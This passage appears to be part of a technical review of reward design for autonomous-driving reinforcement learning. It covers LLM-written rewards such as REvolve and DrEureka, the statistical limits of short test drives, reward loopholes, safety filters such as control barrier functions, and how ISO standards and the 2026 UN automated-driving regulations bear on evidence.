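The baseline is weak under both readings. A success rate can't exceed 100 percent, so the policy trained on the hand-written reward averaged at most about 82 percent and crashed in the rest of these short drives. Insufficient training may partly explain this. Han and colleagues stopped after 20,000 steps, but in Anvar and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained on the simulator's own reward still improved a great deal after that point. The LLM-written reward may therefore have helped the policy learn faster without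 making the fully trained policy much safer.

The drives were also very short. At highway-env's default of one decision per second, 40 decisions take 40 seconds, or about a kilometre of driving. A policy that crashed once an hour on average would still succeed in about 99 percent of such drives.

The language model received collision rates between rounds, so the search optimised for nearly the same quantity that Han and colleagues reported at the end. This is reasonable if the final test used new seeds, but they do not say whether it did. They also do not say whether they used one policy in all three versions or a separate one in each, so the result could reflect policy transfer, reward reuse or both.

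### How little 100 safe drives prove

Suppose a policy had completed all 100 drives without a collision. If its true crash rate per drive is p, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The highest crash rate that would still produce it at least 5 percent of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295.

If a driving policy completes a set of test drives without a crash, the 95 percent upper bound on its crash rate is about 3 divided by the number of drives. A policy with no crashes in 100 drives could therefore still have a crash rate of about 3 percent. One crash in those 100 drives would raise the bound to about 4.7 percent.

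| Collision-free drives of 40 seconds | Upper bound on crashes per drive | Driving time per crash at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 23 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 67 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 11 hours |
| 270,000 | 0.0011% | 1,000 hours |

The bound assumes that nobody used the same drives to choose the policy. Suppose a search trains 20 policies that all crash in 3 percent of drives. Each has about a 5 percent chance of completing 100 drives without a crash, but the chance that at least one of them does so is 62 percent. Choosing that policy and reporting its record makes it look much safer than it is. Testing the chosen policy on fresh seeds avoids this problem.

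The bound also applies only to the kind of traffic tested. Even 270,000 safe drives on a simulated highway without pedestrians would not show how the policy behaves near a crossing.

Testing one policy on many seeds also doesn't measure chance differences between training runs. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) measured these in CARLA with the hand-written reward of an earlier system called Roach. It used the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. Five training runs that differed only in their random seed had an average score of 22 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 14. Two such runs would typically differ by about 16 points. Han and colleagues describe no repeated training runs, so part of their 22 percent could come from chance differences of this kind.

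### Denser traffic

Huang and colleagues tested policy transfer more directly by training policies in a CARLA town with 20 cars and then changing the number of cars without retraining. The table gives the percentage of drives that reached the destination, followed by the percentage that ended in a collision. Each pair covers 30 drives by three separately trained policies.

| Reward | No cars | 20 cars, as in training | 40 cars |
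|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, for smooth control | 90 / 10 | 40 / 60 | 20 / 80 |
| VLM-RL | 77 / 0 | 40 / 10 | 27 / 50 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 70 / 0 | 57 / 20 | 33 / 30 |

In the training traffic of 20 cars, VLM-RL had the fewest collisions, 3 in 30 drives, while DriveVLM-RL had 6. With 40 cars, VLM-RL had 15 and DriveVLM-RL had 9. A tester who stopped at 20 cars would have picked the wrong policy for avoiding collisions on busier roads.

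### Unfamiliar towns

The same policies almost never reached their destination in four CARLA towns where they had not trained. Huang and colleagues ended a drive if the car collided, stayed almost stationary for more than 90 seconds or strayed more than 3 metres from the centre of its lane. Most drives ended in neither an arrival nor a collision (last column below), so the collision figures alone understate how often the policies failed.

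| Reward | Reached destination | Collision | Stuck or out of lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, for smooth control | 14% | 33% | 53% |
| VLM-RL | 7% | 22% | 71% |
| DriveVLM-RL | 6% | 28% | 66% |

A car whose centre is 3 metres from the middle of its lane is usually in the next lane, in oncoming traffic or on the pavement. The rule on leaving the lane ends the drive there, so no collision can follow or be counted. DriveVLM-RL's low impact speeds in these towns are an advantage, but they don't cover crashes that the rule may have prevented.

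None of the three rewards in these tests is code written by a language model. Huang and colleagues also trained policies with a reward of that kind, from REvolve, but tested them only in the training town. Their results for unfamiliar towns therefore show how badly driving policies can transfer in this setup, but not whether REvolve's reward would have done better or worse.

### REvolve's reward in two new environments

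Hazra and colleagues provide the main evidence on reusing an LLM-written driving reward. They trained new policies in two other AirSim environments with each of three rewards: REvolve's best, Eureka's best and the expert-designed one. The first environment had marked lanes and a completely different landscape, with traffic similar to the original's. The second had more traffic, with several cars actively manoeuvring. A human expert also drove in both.

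The table gives the average number of steps before the drive ended. The last column is the score from the hand-written fitness formula.

| Driver | New landscape, out of 1,500 steps | Busier traffic, out of 1,000 steps | Fitness in busier traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 1,500 | 1,000 | 0.75 |
| REvolve | 1,146 | 135 | 0.68 |
| Eureka | 759 | 99 | 0.57 |
| Expert-designed reward | 710 | 71 | 0.48 |

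In the new landscape, REvolve's reward clearly did better than the other two, and policies trained with it lasted about three quarters of the drive. In busier traffic, they lasted less than a seventh of it. REvolve's reward still did best there, but its lead of 36 steps over Eureka's is only slightly larger than the reported spread of about 30 steps for each.

The fitness scores hide this failure. REvolve's 0.68 is 91 percent of the human driver's score, although the human drove more than seven times as long. The published figures only make sense if the formula, which gives −1 for a collision, averages the scores over the steps that the car actually drove. A car that earns 0.69 in each of 134 steps and then crashes averages

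(134 · 0.69 − 1)/135 = 0.68.

The crash lowers the score by only about 0.01, and the 865 steps that the car never drove do not count. If they counted as zero, REvolve would score 0.09 and the human driver would still score 0.75. The human may have lost points for driving sensibly, since slow driving lowers the score and a driver in busy traffic has to slow down.

REvolve Auto used this same formula to select rewards. In light traffic, where most good policies finish the drive, averaging over the steps driven does little harm. In heavy traffic, a search using the formula could rank a policy that drives well for ten seconds and then crashes above one that drives cautiously to the end.

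### Was the reward to blame?

Hazra and colleagues suggest that the policy failed because its vision module sometimes did not detect oncoming cars. The policy received the four most recent camera images and six readings, such as speed and steering angle, so it had to work out how other cars were moving from a very short sequence. This explanation fits the failure of all three rewards in busier traffic, since no reward can teach a policy to avoid a car that its vision module does not detect.

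The reward may also have contributed, because REvolve's winning code can penalise a long wait more than an immediate crash. The car seldom has to wait in light traffic, but it often would among several manoeuvring cars.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the policy the exact positions of the other cars and retraining it with the same reward in the busier environment. If it then lasted for most of the 1,000 steps, the vision module was the main problem. If it still crashed early, they would have good reason to suspect the reward or the learning algorithm.

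### REvolve's reward in CARLA

Huang and colleagues tested REvolve's best rewards in a different simulator, CARLA. They trained new policies in a town with cars, pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles, and tested them on the same ten routes as the other methods. Policies trained with the reward that human raters had selected arrived successfully in 40 percent of drives and collided in the other 60 percent, as did policies trained with the reward that the fitness formula had selected.

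Both REvolve rewards matched the 40 percent success rate of the hand-written reward for smooth control, but the hand-written reward with a speed incentive reached 50 percent. REvolve's advantage over an expert-designed reward in AirSim therefore did not carry over. Collisions were also harder with the REvolve rewards, with an average impact speed of 10.3 km/h for the human-selected version and 7.8 km/h for the other, compared with 6.1 km/h for the smooth-control reward. However, the success rates of both REvolve rewards varied by 20 percentage points across the three training runs, so small differences are weak evidence that one reward is better than another.

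The figures from the end of training are harder to interpret. About 77 percent of episodes with the human-selected reward and 93 percent with the formula-selected one included a collision, compared with 19 percent for DriveVLM-RL. Huang and colleagues conclude that LLM-written reward code cannot reliably encode safe driving in mixed traffic. But an episode could cover 3 kilometres, so a policy that keeps driving has more opportunities to crash. The formula-selected reward had the fewest collisions per kilometre of all twelve methods, at 0.81, compared with 1.61 for DriveVLM-RL.

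The DriveVLM-RL figures are hard to reconcile, because collisions in 19 percent of episodes with an average length of 1.35 kilometres would suggest about 0.14 collisions per kilometre. Very short episodes may have distorted the average. The test drives are clearer and favour DriveVLM-RL, whose policies had about one collision per 930 metres, compared with one per 220 metres for the human-selected REvolve reward.

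The retest also changed the learning setup, the sensor inputs and the available actions. The AirSim policies chose among 66 combinations of steering and throttle, while the CARLA policies set steering, throttle and brake continuously. GPT-4 Turbo had written the reward for a target speed of 32 to 38 km/h, but the retrained policies averaged about 17 km/h. The poor result shows that an engineer can't move the winning code to another simulator and expect the same safety. The reward may still have been good in its original setting, because Booth and colleagues found that changing only the learning algorithm could reorder rewards almost completely.

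Huang and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own method, and they had more reason to tune theirs. Ideally, an independent group would repeat the comparison and put the same effort into every reward.

### A simple hand-written reward in two simulators

Reward searches with language models usually produce a sum of several terms. REvolve's prompt even asks for that form. Jaeger and colleagues argue that such sums are a poor basis for large-scale training and offer a simpler reward that people wrote:

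r = progress · p₁ · p₂ · … − T.

Progress is the percentage of the route covered in one step, so a whole route earns up to 100 points. Each factor p reduces the progress reward if the car breaks a minor rule, such as the speed limit, and is otherwise 1. A collision or a red-light violation ends the drive and subtracts T = 1 point. The reward does not include a preferred speed or lane position. Because the total is limited, the car cannot collect points forever by repeating a harmless action.

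Roach's reward had a loophole of that kind, because it rewarded the car for standing still at a red light. In CARLA the lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so some policies learned to wait through the green phase and collect more reward at the next red. In most training runs this behaviour eventually disappeared, but the final policies still approached green lights more slowly than usual.

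How the two rewards compared depended on the mini-batch size, which is the number of recorded steps the algorithm uses each time it adjusts the policy. The table gives the average driving score over five training runs, with the standard deviation.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, many terms | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL, mostly progress | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

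With the larger batch, many of the Roach policies converged on not driving, which still earned them high rewards for position and direction. The simple reward did not cause this problem. Booth and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in their grid game, but this one occurred in a realistic driving simulator.

A search that trains every candidate briefly with small batches would therefore have kept Roach's reward and discarded the simple one. Jaeger and colleagues then trained for 300 million steps, and the score rose to 64. That took a week on eight A100 processors. Repeating it for each of the 112 rewards in a REvolve search would take more than two years on the same machine, so an automated search has to rely on shorter training and may pick a reward that works well only under those conditions.

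The experiment included no LLM-written reward, so it does not show that language models write worse rewards than people. A language model could also propose a multiplicative reward, and GPT-5.2 moved slightly in that direction when it revised the steering reward in CARLA. But the result does mean that a fair comparison needs a strong hand-written reward, trained in the way that suits it. The expert-designed reward in REvolve and the default reward in highway-env are probably not the best that people can write.

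Jaeger and colleagues also reused their reward to train a new policy in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded real traffic. The policy scored 91.3 out of 100 when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted to the car. The best earlier planner that relied only on learning scored 89.6 and 82.7. A planner built from hand-written rules still did slightly better than the new policy, with 92.8 and 92.1.

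Even this simple reward needed a change for nuPlan. Drives there always last 15 seconds, so a car that reached the end of its route early could earn no more reward and had no incentive to avoid a crash. Jaeger and colleagues added a small bonus for every further moment without a serious infraction. An engineer had to notice the difference in how drives end, which is one of the details Knox and colleagues ask designers to write down.

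The reward would also fail one of Knox and colleagues' checks. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a car that never moves earns nothing. A car that crashes after 99 percent of the route scores only 2 points less than one that drives perfectly. Discounting aside, crashing still never scores higher than careful driving, because the formula doesn't reward speed. But when the only safe choice is to wait, the reward favours taking the risk.

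The results don't show how well the policy would drive in unfamiliar towns, because both benchmarks allow training in the places used for the test. The policy also received exact information about its surroundings instead of camera images. With a driving score of 64, it was far from perfect even on roads it had trained on. It missed motorway exits, and other cars rear-ended it when another vehicle ran a red light.

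### From simulation to a physical robot

A physical vehicle differs from its simulation in many small ways, such as tyre grip, weight and motor delays. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to *Eureka*, tested whether a language model could prepare a policy for such differences, using robots instead of cars. GPT-4 wrote rewards for a four-legged robot with a target speed of 2 metres per second.

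DrEureka added safety instructions to the reward-writing prompt, requiring smooth leg movements, small changes between actions, a steady, level body at a height of 0.34 metres, and joints kept away from their limits. After a first policy was trained, a program changed one physical property of the simulation at a time, such as friction or motor strength, to find the range in which the policy still worked. GPT-4 then chose narrower ranges, and the final policies trained with values drawn at random from them, a technique called domain randomization.

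The table shows results for the real robot on a 5-metre track.

| Reward and training | Speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward and ranges | 1.32 m/s | 4.17 m |
| GPT-4 reward, no safety instructions, no randomization | 0 m/s | 0 m |
| GPT-4 reward with safety instructions, no randomization | 1.21 m/s | 4.17 m |
| GPT-4 reward with safety instructions, randomization, average of 16 settings | 1.66 m/s | 4.64 m |

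The robot could not walk without the safety instructions, but nearly matched the hand-written setup with them. Ma and colleagues explain that a policy can often raise its score in simulation by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally, so a search based on that score favours rewards without safety terms. A search for driving rewards that scores policies only on collisions has the same weakness.

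However, the instructions named the quantities to control and gave a number for one of them, so the experiment does not show that GPT-4 would have included these terms without this guidance. Newer models might need less of it.

In another task, a robot hand had to turn a cube as far as possible in 20 seconds. Policies trained on GPT-4's rewards turned it further on average than the policy trained on the hand-written reward, 4.67 radians compared with 3.24. But they held on to the cube for an average of only 16.3 seconds, and the policy trained on the hand-written reward never dropped it. The hand-written reward was therefore safer if dropping the cube is the failure that matters.

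The method would be harder to use safely with a car. Ma and colleagues had no reliable way to pick the best of the 16 policies in simulation, so they ran all of them on the robot. When they withheld the tested ranges from GPT-4, 15 of the 16 policies moved in a jerky and dangerous way, and many immediately triggered the robot's power cut-off. A small robot can be tested this way in a laboratory, but a car that behaves like this on a road can kill someone. Some driving simulators also lack the properties that would need to vary. For instance, highway-env doesn't model tyre grip, so a policy can't practise there on slippery roads.

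Hazra and colleagues name DrEureka as a possible model for bringing REvolve's rewards to real vehicles, but leave this to future work. Jaeger and colleagues do the same with their hand-written reward.

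## Safeguards outside the reward and what standards require

Engineers can protect a car against mistakes in its reward by putting some safety requirements outside the reward. They can limit the expected number of collisions during training, rank driving rules so that comfort never outweighs safety, or add a program that checks each action before the car carries it out. All three methods still depend on someone describing danger correctly.

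### A limit on collisions during training

In constrained reinforcement learning, the simulator returns a cost as well as a reward after every step. The cost could be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The algorithm looks for the policy π that maximizes

J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected cost per drive and d is the highest cost that people accept. A common method combines these in one formula, the Lagrangian:

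L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d).

The multiplier λ works like a collision penalty, except that the algorithm finds its size. After each round of training, it replaces λ with

max(0, λ + η · (J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. The penalty grows while the policy crashes too often and shrinks when it crashes less than the limit allows.

In the earlier highway comparison, driving fast earned 40 points and driving slowly earned 32. Suppose the fast car crashes in 2 percent of drives, the slow car never crashes and the limit is one crash per 1,000 drives. If we ignore the points lost when a crash ends a drive early, driving fast scores higher as long as λ is below 8/0.02 = 400. If η is 1,000 and λ starts at 0, each fast round raises λ by 1,000 · (0.02 − 0.001) = 19. After 22 rounds λ is 418, and the policy slows down. Each slow round then lowers λ by 1, so after 19 slow rounds λ is 399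 and the policy speeds up again for one round.

One round in 20 is therefore fast, and the average crash rate equals the limit. But the fast policy crashes at 20 times the limit, and engineers get that policy if training stops in a fast round. Real algorithms change the policy more gradually, which makes the swings smaller, but engineers still need to test the policy they keep. Confirming a limit of one crash per 1,000 drives takes about 3,000 drives without a crash.

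The main advantage of such a limit is that people can discuss "one crash per 1,000 drives" more easily than a reward weight of 0.6. But the limit applies only to the average over the training traffic, so a policy that drives badly near crossings could still meet it by driving very safely on open roads, if crossings are rare enough in training.

### Rules in order of priority

When an ordered set of rules ranks safety above comfort, no gain in comfort can make up for a loss in safety. The program compares two plans on the most important rule first and considers the next rule only if they tie. If one plan has a collision risk of 1 in 10,000 and another has a risk of 1 in 1,000, the program chooses the first, no matter how hard the car has to brake.

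When rules are strictly ranked, a lower rule matters only if plans tie on every higher one, which almost never happens. Passing a parked van is slightly riskier than waiting behind it, so a car that followed the ranking strictly might wait forever. Designers therefore have to treat small differences as ties, but this can make the ranking of plans circular. Suppose risk differences below 1 in 1,000 count as ties, and plans A, B and C have risks of 0, 0.8 and 1.6 in 1,000. C is the most comfortable and A the least. C then ranks above B and B above A on comfort, but A ranks above C on safety.

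A fixed threshold avoids this loop by treating all risks below, say, 1 in a million as equally safe. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and the program must estimate very small risks reliably.

### Checking each action in LA-RL

While the car is driving, a filter predicts the result of an action and changes the action if that result would be unsafe. *LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combined such a filter with a learned policy in highway-env.

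The policy in LA-RL is a small language model, SmolLM2, with 135 million parameters. It takes the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles as input and chooses whether the car moves left, moves right or stays in its lane. A planner then calculates the steering and acceleration. The researchers wrote the reward, so LA-RL shows how a filter behaves but does not test whether a filter can compensate for a bad reward written by a model.

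The planner measures the spare distance to the vehicle ahead with a function called a control barrier function:

h = |x − xᵢ| − αv − r.

Here x and xᵢ are the positions of the two vehicles, v is the car's speed, α sets how much extra distance each unit of speed requires and r is a fixed safety distance. The car is in the safe region if h is at least 0. From one step to the next, the planner has to satisfy

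h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now),

with γ between 0 and 1. (This γ is not the discount factor.) If h starts at 0 or above and every step satisfies the condition, h never becomes negative. A similar function keeps a sideways distance from vehicles in the next lane.

Shu and colleagues set γ to 0.8 and use steps of 0.2 seconds, so a car with 10 metres to spare must have at least 2 metres left after one step. This limit is loose, because a car closing in at 10 metres per second uses up only 2 metres per step, and the condition does not restrict it until it has less than 2.5 metres to spare.

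The planner gets more warning by planning ten steps (two seconds) ahead, carrying out only the first and then planning again. A car at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres in two seconds but needs about 69 metres to stop when braking at 6.5 m/s². The planner could therefore react too late to a stationary obstacle unless the term αv adds enough distance. Shu and colleagues do not give their value of α.

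The mathematical guarantee also depends on several assumptions. The planner uses exact positions and a simplified motion model that leaves out tyre grip, and it needs the other vehicles' positions over the next two seconds. Shu and colleagues do not describe how it predicts these. A safe action must also exist, which may not be true if another driver cuts in sharply.

### What happens when no safe action exists

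A strict planner has no solution when no plan satisfies every condition. LA-RL's planner can instead violate a condition by an amount called slack, which adds a penalty to its own calculation. For example, if the car has 1 metre to spare, the condition requires at least 0.2 metres after the next step. If another vehicle suddenly cuts in and the best achievable margin is −1 metre, the planner allows a violation of 1.2 metres and continues.

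The slack is sensible, because braking hard with too little distance is better than having no plan, but it removes the strict guarantee. The abstract states that the slack allows more exploration "without compromising safety", although the planner can leave the region the researchers defined as safe.

Shu and colleagues tested each method in 100 one-minute drives per traffic density on a three-lane highway, after training a separate policy for each density. The table gives the percentage of successful drives.

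| Method | Light traffic | Medium | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training (PPO with an attention network) | 94 | 22 | 2 |
| SO-DM, planner without slack | 32 | 3 | 0 |
| DRB-FSM, planner without slack | 29 | 10 | 2 |
| LA-RL | 100 | 98 | 84 |

A drive counted as a failure if the car collided or the planner could not find a solution, and the results do not separate the two. The poor results of SO-DM and DRB-FSM may therefore include drives that ended without a crash. Shu and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the lack of slack, which left the planners without a solution or made them slow down too late.

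LA-RL did much better than the alternatives, but in dense traffic it still failed in 16 of 100 one-minute drives, or about once every six minutes. Its perfect score in light traffic is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 percent per drive.

In another test, they trained LA-RL on a four-lane highway and also ran the same policy on five lanes with denser traffic. It succeeded in 97.5 percent of 30-second drives on the original highway and in 92.5 and 80 percent in the two busier settings. The best earlier system in the comparison, Hybrid-Driving, scored 80, 72.5 and 45 percent. These percentages are consistent with 40 drives per setting.

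Replacing the custom reward with highway-env's default reward lowered LA-RL's success rates only to 92.5, 85 and 80 percent, a difference of at most three of the 40 drives in each setting. This suggests that the planner makes safety less dependent on the reward. The evidence is incomplete because Shu and colleagues did not test the same policy without its planner. They did lower the penalty for slack, and the success rates fell to 90, 87.5 and 77.5 percent, again a difference of only a few drives.

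The planner does not correct everything the reward encourages. LA-RL's reward gives 0.4 for a lane change, and on one of the five-lane highways the car changed lanes 9.2 times in an average drive of 28 seconds, or about once every three seconds. Shu and colleagues count frequent lane changes as a strength, but passengers might dislike them. With the default reward, which has no lane-change bonus, the car changed lanes even more often, so the bonus cannot be the only cause.

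Training with a filter can also make a policy depend on it. If the planner prevents every collision that a bad lane choice would have caused, the policy never receives the collision penalty for that choice. The policy may then drive badly if the planner fails or is replaced.

### When a language model writes the safeguard

A language model could write the cost, the ordered rules or the barrier function, and an error there may do more harm than the same error in a reward. If it writes a cost of −1 for a collision instead of 1, the expected cost can never exceed the limit, so λ stays at 0 and the training log shows the constraint as satisfied in every round.

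In an ordered set of rules, a rule wrongly placed near the top overrides the rules below it. If a model ranks "never cross a solid line" above "leave room for cyclists", the car will squeeze past a cyclist to avoid touching the line, even when there is no other traffic.

A barrier function can contain errors that appear only in some conditions. Suppose the cars are 5 metres long and the model sets r, measured between their centres, to 4 metres. In a stationary queue, αv is 0, so the function would treat two cars that overlap by a metre as safely apart. At 24 metres per second with α at 0.5 seconds, the function requires 16 metres between centres, which leaves 11 metres between bumpers. Tests on a fast-moving highway would therefore probably miss the mistake.

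A safeguard protects against errors in the reward only if it does not contain the same errors. The simplest precaution is to have a person write the safeguard without using the model's reward code. A safeguard based on one distance formula is also much easier to test than a reward with six weighted terms.

### Evidence for an assurance case

None of these protections removes the need to show that the finished car is safe. The argument that it is safe is called an assurance case, though regulators usually call it a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's summary of the new UN rules, describes it as a structured argument based on evidence. For a policy trained with a model-written reward or tested in model-written scenarios, that evidence should make it possible to trace and challenge what the model contributed.

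The records should include the prompts, any source code in them, the exact model version and the settings that control randomness. They should also include the outputs, because the same prompt may give a different answer next time and the provider may withdraw the model. The developer should keep rejected candidates too, so that an assessor knows how many policies the developer chose from. If a model scored the driving directly, the developer should keep a copy of that model, which is possible with open models but usually not with hosted ones.

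A named person should approve the objective. Reading the code is not enough, since the highway rewards looked reasonable line by line. The approver should also see the results of the eight reward checks and, above all, the crash probability at which the reward starts to favour driving faster, so that the approval covers a stated level of risk.

Developers should write the acceptance metrics before the search starts and keep the results out of the prompts. A metric can be independent of the reward and still be poor. REvolve's fitness formula was separate from the reward, yet it gave fairly high scores to policies that soon crashed in busy traffic. Developers can check for this by scoring some obviously bad drives.

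Safety metrics can also be tested against recorded crashes. A European Commission paper, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, used data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving better than time to collision did, scoring 0.883 compared with 0.832 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A metric based only on time to collision may therefore miss some dangerous driving that a distance measure would catch.

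The final scenarios should be new to the policy, and their author should not have seen the reward code. Using a different author reduces the risk of shared blind spots. Exposure weights are still needed to turn the results into a crash rate. *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software*, by Nouri, Andersson and colleagues (2025), offers a partial example of this separation between authors. In their system, built in an industrial setting with Volvo Cars, language models write driving functions such as cruise control, the user supplies the scenarios and test cases, and engineers review the code after simulation. However, the test reports go back to the model for corrections, so the same tests could not also serve as a final evaluation.

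Developers should repeat the tests after any change to the reward, prompt, simulator or learning setup. Booth and colleagues' experiment shows why even a new discount factor calls for retesting. Developers need to retest after a change of model version only if somebody uses the new version to produce a new reward, scenario or score.

### What the technical standards cover

ISO 26262, the main standard for vehicle electronics and software, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. A policy that takes too many risks because its reward favours them has not malfunctioned, so that hazard falls under ISO 21448. This standard covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as those caused by an inadequate specification.

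ISO 21448 classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and show that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. Generated scenarios can help to find unknown hazards, but generating more of them will not reveal a hazard that the language model never includes.

ISO 34502 describes how to use scenarios to evaluate automated driving. Its criterion is whether a risk was reasonably foreseeable and preventable, so the share of scripts that run or end in a collision would be of little use as evidence. The 2022 edition applies to limited-access highways, so it doesn't cover city streets, where a cyclist is most likely to emerge from behind a parked van.

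The part of ISO 26262 on confidence in software tools could apply to the language model itself. It asks two questions about a tool:

1. Could an error in the tool put a fault into safety-related software, or let one go unnoticed?
2. How likely is the rest of the development process to prevent or catch that error?

A model that writes rewards could plausibly introduce errors, and whether the process would catch them depends on the tests. If people wrote the tests independently, the process may catch most errors, and the standard then requires little additional evidence about the tool. If the same model wrote the tests, detection is much less certain and the developer has to justify the tool. The standard accepts evidence such as a record of successful use, an evaluation of how the tool was developed, or validation of the tool. Independent tests are more practical, because a carmaker can rarely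 inspect how an AI company developed its model, and a new version weakens any record built up with the old one.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is about AI in road vehicles, so its subject includes learned driving policies. According to its published scope, it gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods, and a language model that writes rewards during development is such a tool. The trained policy would still need evidence about its data, training and testing.

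UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, centers on the safety case and calls for an independent assessment. It leaves the developer to choose and justify the technology. An assessor could ask for every record described above, but only if they knew a language model was involved.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262, the 2022 editions of ISO 21448 and ISO 34502, and the 2023 edition of UL 4600 all predate Eureka, so they are very unlikely to mention rewards written by language models. Nouri and colleagues state that code from language models must follow the processes of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, including code review and validation. They note that knowledge about such new technologies is "not yet publicly documented as standards or regulations". Their case is simpler than that of a reward, because the code they generate is meant to control the car. Reward code is used in training and is not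 installed in the car, so a review limited to the vehicle's software would miss it.

### The UN rules in late 2026

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems under separate treaties. The two sets share a technical approach but have different legal effects.

The first is a global technical regulation, now No. 26. Twelve parties, including the United States, China, Japan and the EU, voted for it on 24 June and three countries abstained, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the record kept by the UN commission that hosts the forum. It does not automatically become national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency, explains that each party is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of it, but can give notice that it is unable to.

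The second is UN Regulation No. 185, which sets conditions for approving vehicles. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, and would enter into force the same day. In late 2026, the objection period was still open and was due to close at the end of January 2027.

UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the regulations rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict tests with pass marks. Automated driving systems must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers choose how to apply this standard, as long as they explain their choice.

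Manufacturers can use simulation as evidence, but UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria. This means the manufacturer has to show that the simulator predicts real behaviour well enough for the purpose. The EU's existing rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, also set criteria for judging results from virtual tests.

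A simulator can be credible while its scenarios are a poor sample of traffic. For example, it might reproduce braking distances perfectly in 1,000 tests that never include a cyclist. The UN texts provide an independent list of hazards. According to UNECE's record, an annex lists the behaviour of animals as specifically as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Comparing generated scenarios with such a list could reveal hazards that a language model left out.

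The official summaries of the two regulations do not mention rewards or tests written by language models, though the full texts or their annexes might. The draft global regulation contained a statement on the use of artificial intelligence, which the industry associations CLEPA and OICA proposed to clarify in *ADS* (2025).

Work on AI continues separately. According to UNECE, the forum discussed guidance on AI in vehicles in 2024, when Canada and the European Commission saw no need to endorse a document that would keep changing. A new reference document on AI is due in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027. The update may include chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods.

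### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

Siddartha Khastgir, who heads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, welcomed the UN rules as "technology neutral" in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). There is a good case for this approach, because a faulty reward can endanger pedestrians whoever wrote it. People wrote all the faulty rewards that Knox and colleagues found, so a special rule for language models would not have covered any of them. Such a rule might also become outdated quickly, and manufacturers could avoid it by having an engineer make small edits to the model's code.

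A neutral safety case can already cover the problem, because the manufacturer has to justify the car's behaviour whatever produced it. Russia's expert went further in earlier UN talks, arguing, according to UNECE, that AI is a design feature that needs no design rules and that audits could deal with the risks. But he also said that the performance of AI systems was impossible to verify, which makes it harder to rely on results alone.

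The argument for a gap starts from the limits of testing. The origin of a car's reward matters because tests cover only a small sample of traffic and cannot measure the car's safety completely. Assessors therefore also have to judge how the developer produced the car and chose the tests. A safety case could present a reward and 10,000 passed scenarios as two separate pieces of evidence without mentioning that one model wrote both. Unless the assessor asks who wrote them, the scenario results will look more independent of the reward than they are.

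In a UN working paper, the UK found requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision. In another, Japan proposed considering specific provisions for systems in which one AI model does the whole driving task, because their decisions are hard to trace after an accident. Neither paper is about language models that write rewards or scenarios, but both suggest that general wording leaves open how to check an AI system.

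Retesting is another open question. In 2022, the UN working party held that a new version of AI software relevant to a vehicle's approval needs approval again, according to the discussion of FIA's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed managing AI through company processes, including change control, partly to avoid new approvals for model updates. This could save a lot of unnecessary work, but for a policy retrained on a revised reward, the process would need to include a full set of new driving tests, because a small change in the reward code can change how the policy drives in every situation.

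The gap seems to be more in the guidance on evidence than in the legal requirements. Assessors could ask every manufacturer who or what wrote the training objective and the tests, whether the two were independent, and who approved them. They could ask the same questions if a single engineer wrote both, so the rules could stay technology-neutral. According to GlobalAutoRegs, GRVA, the UN working party responsible for automated vehicles, submitted a guidance document in November 2026 that covers test environments and the structure of safety cases. The questions would fit in that document without a new regulation.
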